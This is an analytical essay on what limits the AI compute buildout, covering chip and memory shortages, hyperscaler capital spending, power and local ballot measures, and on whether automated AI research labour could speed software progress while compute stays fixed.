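Unused equipment and rents should indicate what is limiting the buildout. Chips sitting in warehouses suggest a shortage of buildings or power, while finished but empty data centres suggest a shortage of chips. If every chip is in use and rents are rising, customers want more than the whole supply chain can deliver. Falling rents mean that customers have run out of either uses or money.

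Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. The gap comes from Epoch AI's assumed delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, not from a count of idle chips. When sales grow this quickly, even an ordinary delay means that a large share of all chips ever sold are not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, so there, at least, chips were not piling up for lack of space.

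Rental prices are better evidence. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although AI chips usually become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A 30% rise from the $2 an hour assumed earlier would increase the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run from $225 million to about $290 million. A lab that raised 30% more money over those months could have rented no more compute than before.

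### From processors to memory

In 2024, processors were the scarce item. Buyers waited tens of weeks for H100s, according to a 2025 analysis of construction times by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. A determined buyer could put up the building in less time. Elon Musk's company xAI finished Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

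By mid-2026, the shortage had spread to the parts around the processor. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. In November, TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that Samsung had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2027. According to Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (2026), Micron, another memory maker, had committed more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments and could not see when supply would catch up with demand. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, was taking orders for 2028.

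Meanwhile, processor output was rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Despite these shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Counting operations also understates the growth in what labs can do with the hardware. In a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

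### Who pays

The table, based on Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), gives the capital spending of the four largest American cloud and internet companies. Most of this spending goes to AI. Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Spending expected for 2026, as of January | As of October | Spent in July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
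| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion | about $45 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion |

The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft had the money to meet its 2026 spending forecast, but lowered the forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

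Other companies are closer to their financial limits. Since 2023, capital spending at the five biggest cloud companies, including Oracle, has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. From those trends, Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet (Google's parent) would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. Alphabet and Meta both reached it sooner. Fitzgerald reports that they and Amazon all spent more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in (negative free cash flow). A European fine and a build-up of chips for sale added to Google's $9.1 billion shortfall, so one quarter may exaggerate the change.

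All five companies remain profitable and can still borrow. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also lists large leases among the ways they now pay for data centres. Microsoft still generates plenty of cash, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between it and rivals that rely more on capital markets.

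Smaller cloud companies have less financial room. Duprey reports that CoreWeave lost $709 million in a single quarter and that the net debt of IREN, a similar company, rose to $4.43 billion. In October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders behind the boom. The title's claim fits CoreWeave better than Microsoft. Companies face different limits at the same time, so a lab that rents from several of them can find one short of memory and another short of credit.

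Lenders worry because of the labs' spending commitments. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has also committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030. The 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost around $380 billion.

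OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity, so other companies must first raise much of the money to build it, relying on OpenAI's promise to pay later. Nvidia, one of the backers, expects AI labs that it supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year, so part of the demand for its chips depends on its willingness to finance the buyers.

### Whether there is a shortage or a glut

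OpenAI's two most senior executives seem to disagree about what comes next. In June 2026, Brockman told Big Technology that the world would not have enough compute to meet all the demand. He said that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

On November 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that many companies now make AI chips and that they talk to the same suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He had earlier warned that some newer cloud companies were planning vast capacity without enough revenue or buyers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张* ("However strong demand for compute is, it can't support such crazy expansion"). He thought the whole industry could suffer if that spread and caused economic trouble, but he believed OpenAI's own investment had clear demand behind it.

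Brockman's and Altman's positions are compatible. Brockman was describing what people might use if they could have it, which is weak evidence of what they will pay for. Altman expects demand to keep growing in the long run. His only doubt is whether supply will match it over shorter periods.

Altman's warning makes order books weaker evidence of a shortage. Suppose OpenAI will buy a million chips next year, and three chipmakers each expect to sell it 600,000. Together they order memory for 1.8 million chips. The memory makers see a severe shortage, but 800,000 of those chips have no buyer. If the chipmakers have signed firm contracts, they must still pay for the memory, and they and their lenders bear the loss.

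Altman also had a reason to say this, since suppliers who fear a glut give large customers better prices. Earlier that month he had met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the head of SK, whose subsidiary SK hynix makes the same kind of memory. Neither company announced a new deal.

By late November, investors shared the worry, which The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* identified as a chip glut. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in the month to November 17, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned that month, so the fall is a poor measure of expected demand for chips.

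A glut of computing capacity should first show up as lower rental prices, and the evidence from customers shows no sign of one. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that used to rent all their capacity and now struggle to find enough. If rental prices fell sharply, CoreWeave and its lenders would lose money while labs got cheaper compute, at least until the losses stopped new construction.

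### Electricity and local votes

Power supply more clearly limits where companies can build than how much. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, identifies grid capacity as the constraint on data centres in Europe. In the US, the largest power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Even so, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power constraints have evidently not stopped the biggest projects so far, though they may have determined which ones went ahead and who got the power.

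Local consent became a visible problem for the buildout on November 3, 2026, when US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction across 10 states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

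Two weeks later, Altman said that data centres would get built, but accepted that the industry's current way of building them and dealing with the public was not working (Kitson, *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres*, 2026). He also suggested that the US had plenty of room (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers*, 2026). He may be right, and a town's refusal doesn't reduce the national total if the developer finds another site. But each move takes time, and the next town may vote the same way. Counting the measures doesn't show how many megawatts the votes blocked, so their effect on compute is still unknown.

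### Labs with more chips than results

If capital were enough, the labs with the most hardware should have the best models. xAI came closest to testing this with Grok 3, which it trained on its Colossus cluster and released in February 2025. A critic of MIRI's catch-up estimate singled out Grok 3 and one other model as inefficient.

Grok 4 repeated the pattern with the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, which would cost $225 million instead of $1.1 billion at the earlier rental price. Capital and fast building brought xAI, founded only in 2023, to roughly the level of the leading labs but did not give it a lasting lead.

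In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the payment covered only that site, it would come to:

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) = $5.70 per H100-hour

The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. xAI could earn more by renting its chips to a competitor than by using them itself. It still planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, and may have welcomed a tenant for its older site.

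Anthropic had been more cautious about buying compute. Its cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had accused some rivals of "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly on compute. Then its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because programmers wanted its models, and it ran short of compute. Parekh, in *AI*, described the shortage as throttling the company's growth. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, concluded that Altman had been right to buy early and that Anthropic would probably suffer for its caution. Anthropic did have to pay expensive rent, but because its product was popular, it could raise the money and get a whole data centre within months.

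Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a less clear example of large compute bringing modest returns. Developers widely found it disappointing, and Meta had plenty of chips. By the end of that year, it owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. But Meta used much of that hardware to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released use 17 billion parameters per token and were trained on about 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, according to Meta's model card. By the usual formula, their training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek V3. Llama 4 is therefore evidence that a rich company can fail to turn its chips into a leading model, rather than that an enormous training run gave poor results.

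Meta responded by offering researchers enormous pay packages and "industry-leading levels of compute". It also signed large deals to rent computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its managers evidently thought that Meta lacked people more than chips, and that the new people would need more chips too. Meta's newest product, an agent called Muse, still takes a lot of compute to run. Meta told investors that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, a saving too large to come from cheaper chips alone.

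### Why bigger projects take longer

Labs' compute has recently grown faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, their share would multiply by about 1.5 each year and reach 100% in less than four years. Well before then, their growth would have to slow towards that of the world total, or the total would have to grow faster.

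Edelman and Ho argue that speeding up gets harder as the scale increases, because each larger step requires a slower kind of construction. The table gives their estimates.

| What a lab needs | Size of investment | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
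| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. This matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one step, wait for the resulting product to earn money, and then decide on the next. Longer construction makes each wait longer. At the growth rate of 2025, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035.

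Events since then fit only part of the argument. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Edelman and Ho wrote, and roughly tripled in 2026, so the slowdown had not reached the company. Companies have also made purchase commitments years ahead instead of waiting for results. By the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases. Such contracts let construction start earlier but make misjudging demand far more expensive. Edelman and Ho accept that builders can shorten the delays, as xAI did, and are much more certain of the effect's direction than of its size.

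The size of the economy also limits the buildout. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If the leading labs already used most of the world's AI compute and still wanted theirs to grow fourfold a year, the whole industry's compute would have to grow that fast. With chips improving 30% a year, spending would need to rise about threefold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI first makes the economy grow much faster.

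Financial analysts expect spending to level off from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the large cloud companies' spending rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026, then to between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The world's stock of AI compute would still grow, because old chips keep running while companies add better ones. If the compute each dollar buys keeps improving by 30% a year, the stock would be growing about 1.5-fold a year by 2030, down from 2.6-fold recently.

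These forecasts have a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. A flat forecast four years ahead may mean only that analysts are reluctant to predict further growth.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

A slowdown in compute would affect progress twice if labs also need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on this. They measure capability by the time horizon, a unit from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

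time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experimental compute)^λ

F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second line by efficiency gives its growth rate:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ efficiency^β

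This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires:

growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

If experimental compute stopped growing, the bottom would keep rising while the top stood still, and efficiency would improve more and more slowly. Assuming that labs divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, the growth of the time horizon becomes proportional to the growth of total R&D compute:

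growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With fixed methods, ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. If experimental compute also rises tenfold and efficiency has time to respond, the exponent becomes 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.885 and the horizon grows 7.7-fold. If compute growth slowed, much of the lost progress would therefore result from labs being unable to run as many experiments.

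The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delay for a one-week horizon is two years, but it grows to seven if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

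The evidence for a constant γ comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how well each model balanced parameters and data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. They call the overall results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

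The model fits later progress less well. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Under the proportional rule, the logarithmic growth rate of compute should also have nearly doubled. But OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but something besides the quantity of compute seems to have sped up progress.

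The model assumes that experimental compute alone determines how fast efficiency improves, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. This assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a version that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

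The difference is surprisingly small given labour's large weight, because most of the effect of compute remains in training and because OpenAI's staff, the measure of labour, grew only 1.6-fold a year. If AI agents can do the same research, labour could grow many times faster, and the delay would depend on how much the agents can discover without more experiments.

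## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed compute

Once AI can do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Labs now employ thousands of researchers. If the developer had no extra chips for testing ideas, the effect of the added labour on software progress would depend on how easily labour can replace experimental compute.

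### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

R = [aL^p + (1 − a)E^p]^(1/p)

Here R is research output, the speed at which software improves. L is research labour, E is experimental compute, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. How easily one input replaces the other depends on p, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). If L and E both equal 1 today, R also equals 1.

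Take a = 0.5 and p = −0.2, which gives an elasticity of 0.83. Compute is fixed, so E^p stays at 1. Because p is negative, L^p shrinks as labour grows. With 900 times as much labour, L^p is 0.257:

R = (0.5 × 0.257 + 0.5)^(−5) = 10.2

With unlimited labour, L^p falls to zero:

R = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Software would improve at most 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers were added. Most of the ceilings in the next table come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, and all assume a = 0.5.

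| p | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no ceiling |

When p is close to zero, a small change in p moves the ceiling enormously but has much less effect on the research speed expected from a 900-fold increase in labour. People who disagree about the ceiling may therefore still expect similar speeds in the early stages. The ceiling also assumes that research stays as difficult as it is today. If ideas get harder to find, a lab that has reached its ceiling will start to slow down.

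### Two opposite estimates from the same four labs

Economists' estimates of p mostly come from factories and other ordinary businesses. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

Their method relies on prices. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. The formula above implies:

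ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, the lab would use four times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of zero, it would keep the same ratio, because extra compute would be useless without extra people.

In this baseline version, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to a p of 0.61 and makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Because p is positive, there is no ceiling on how much additional labour can speed up research when compute is fixed. With a = 0.5, the formula predicts that a 900-fold rise in labour would make research about 300 times as fast.

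They then tried a version in which researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labs need people and experiments in fixed proportion, so extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab also ran more experiments.

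The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Labs used far more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute replaces labour. But the size of training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, which raised the cost of each near-frontier experiment relative to a researcher. In the data, labs still ran just as many of these experiments.

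That last point is an assumption, though, and it is the main reason the data cannot show which version is right. Nobody outside the labs knows their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu applied OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio, one dollar on research compute to three on training compute, to every lab in every year. As they acknowledge, this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If labs cut back on such experiments as they became more expensive, the true elasticity is higher than the estimate. The ratio does seem to change, as it did at the Allen Institute when training became more complicated.

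The same assumption weakens their one statistical argument for the near-frontier version. They argue that if the baseline were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimated elasticity, but it changes a great deal. But research compute in this dataset is always exactly a third of training compute, so the added variable nearly duplicates the variable being explained. The estimate could easily have collapsed even if the baseline were right.

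When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below 1, which would make labour and compute complements and implies a ceiling of roughly 300. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49, with a margin of error too wide to rule out 1. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check. There are only 27 observations, the headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Wages, compute prices and training budgets also moved fairly steadily over the decade, so it is hard to tell a response to prices from a trend.

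If the elasticity is below 1, adding research labour while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu show that software progress could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next one easier to find. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would have made accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### The bottleneck argument and Davidson's replies

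Sceptics of a software-only acceleration point out that machine learning is an experimental subject, and experiments take compute. Better researchers can waste less of it, but only until they are choosing and running experiments about as well as possible. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find while the number of experiments stays the same, so progress slows. Evidence from other industries suggests that this point would come early. Davidson disputes each step of this argument.

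Davidson questions the premise that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. He says researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, or work on things that need few large runs, such as scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Under the formula, the scarcest input limits the pace of research. Davidson thinks there may instead be several ways to make progress, and a lab needs only one that isn't short of compute.

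Small experiments can mislead because an innovation's effect may depend on scale. If its advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's apparently did, a small test can miss it, and some techniques that help small models do nothing for large ones. Researchers can partly get round this by measuring how an advantage changes across several small scales. Chan and colleagues point out that people already extrapolate from very small runs, citing the two best-known papers on scaling laws. But one of those papers is the source of the Kaplan rule, which the other corrected with a large and expensive set of experiments. Extrapolation works, but a lab that relied on it alone could have gone on using the wrong rule for years.

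The sceptics also assume there is limited room to choose experiments better. Davidson answers that economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers to a business, whereas AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. He finds it implausible that the speed-up is capped below 10 times, and somewhat implausible that it is capped below 30, given everything a huge supply of talent could do, from stopping bad experiments early to speeding up every piece of code.

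This part of his case rests most on intuition. A sixfold gain fits under a ceiling of 10, so the survey is evidence only against the lowest ceilings in the table. He bases his claim that the ceiling must be higher on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that it is low.

He also disputes the premise that the number of experiments is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software therefore increases both inputs. In the formula, doubling L and E together doubles R whatever the value of p, so the ceiling disappears.

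Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the opposite possibility, that software progress might not greatly reduce the compute that useful experiments need. One reason comes from the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which better algorithms make experiments and the lab's largest model more powerful by the same factor. If researchers have to test ideas on something close to that largest model, the number of tests they can run doesn't change. The disagreement is about whether researchers in a few years could still learn what they need from a model as capable as today's best.

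Davidson objects that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have hidden part of a slowdown. Measured progress is also a poor guide here, because scale-dependent gains can hide a fall in new discoveries.

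The evidence from other industries is the easiest to discount. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch AI has used it to argue that a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of p run from about −1.2 to −0.15. He objects that such studies typically cover businesses in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to p = 0, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks, although they would probably need some experiments to learn which new way of working was better.

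Davidson estimates that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. At the growth rates used earlier, 12- to 50-fold a year, this would be about three to five years of ordinary progress. A few months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimated a roughly 60% chance that such an acceleration would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Davidson describes his own numbers as very tentative, and the evidence about p doesn't justify more confidence.

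### What five lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies a version of this question. They were to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. Each researcher estimated how much sooner a given amount of AI progress would arrive. Most also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments had no bugs, were better designed, or were run at a smaller scale wherever possible.

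| Researcher | Overall speed-up | No bugs | Better design | Smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | about 3 times | 1.5–2 | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Most of the researchers named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They agreed much less about how much cleverness could help. Their estimates of the time that smaller experiments might save ranged from 5% to 90%. One researcher thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly would not be much better than what competent people do already. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgement about which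 to run could help a great deal.

With a = 0.5, p is −1 if 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up, and about −0.07 if it gives a 20-fold speed-up. The estimates from five well-placed people therefore span nearly the whole range in the earlier table.

The interviewers also told the interviewees that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and that the AI copies would have extra compute to run on. The estimates therefore show how much labour might add while compute is growing, which is probably more than it would add over several years without growth. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once the readily available advances had been made, unless compute grew too. The interviews took place in March 2024, before the first reasoning model, and the interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional contacts.

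### A company with very slow researchers

It may be easier to picture having much less labour than having 900 times as much. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
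| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading lab | a leading lab after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. One calendar year gives them 50 years of thinking time, so for each year of thinking, the lab's 10 million chips give them only as much compute as 200,000 chips would give human researchers. SlowCorp is the reverse, a lab whose staff have one week to use a year's worth of compute.

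Most people would expect SlowCorp to waste nearly all of its chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they argue it should bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would progress much more slowly than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little faster, has to explain why extra labour happens to stop helping at the level today's labs have.

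The substitution formula offers one explanation. At p = −0.2, cutting labour 250-fold, roughly as at SlowCorp, makes research 33 times slower, while raising it 2,500-fold, as at AutomatedCorp, makes research only 12 times faster. At p = −1, the same changes make research about 125 times slower and twice as fast, respectively. It is therefore consistent to expect a severe slowdown at SlowCorp and a modest gain at AutomatedCorp. Today's position is special because labs choose it by spending money on people and chips until neither looks much scarcer than the other. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, which yields far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly benefits from a hundred times as much.

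They doubt that this matters much in AI. Companies cannot buy researchers who think 50 times as fast at any price, so in that respect they were never free to choose the best mix. The compute available for research has also grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and at no point did the extra compute become useless for lack of people. This is good evidence against a very low p, at least if raw compute is the right input. A commenter on the essay objected that, on the bottleneck view, the scarce input is instead near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow over that period. The reply was that a lab with a vast research staff could stop making its largest models bigger and run many experiments near a smaller size, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP. The lab would give up some capability for faster research, and whether that is worthwhile depends again on how much scale matters.

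### Experiments that would help to settle it

The question remains open after more than a year of further argument. In a July 2026 research note, METR listed shortages of experiments, data and compute among the reasons why an acceleration might not last, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In September, Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, called the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software-only acceleration looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that much.

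Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that more statistical analysis of the same poor records will not help much. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. At real labs, the best researchers tend to have the most compute, and random assignment would remove that correlation. They also propose testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones.

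A trial could estimate p most directly by varying labour as well, for example by giving some teams many more AI assistants. If p is zero, extra assistants should speed up a team by the same factor however many chips it has. If p is negative, they should help much more when chips are plentiful. The NanoGPT speedrun would be a cheap way to try this, but a result for a model that trains in seconds might not hold for a large one. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the same problem with their own proposal. Testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

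Researchers often summarise the prospects for acceleration by the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration. In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill find central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models when they treat all research input as labour that AI can supply. But they estimate, mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, that compute makes up about two-thirds of a lab's research spending. If that compute is fixed and p is zero, only the remaining third of the input can grow, so the returns fall to a third of those estimates, below 1 in every case.

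The same spending share lowers the ceilings given earlier, which assumed that labour and compute had equal weight. With a = 1/3 and p = −0.2, unlimited labour makes research only 7.6 times as fast, instead of 32 times.

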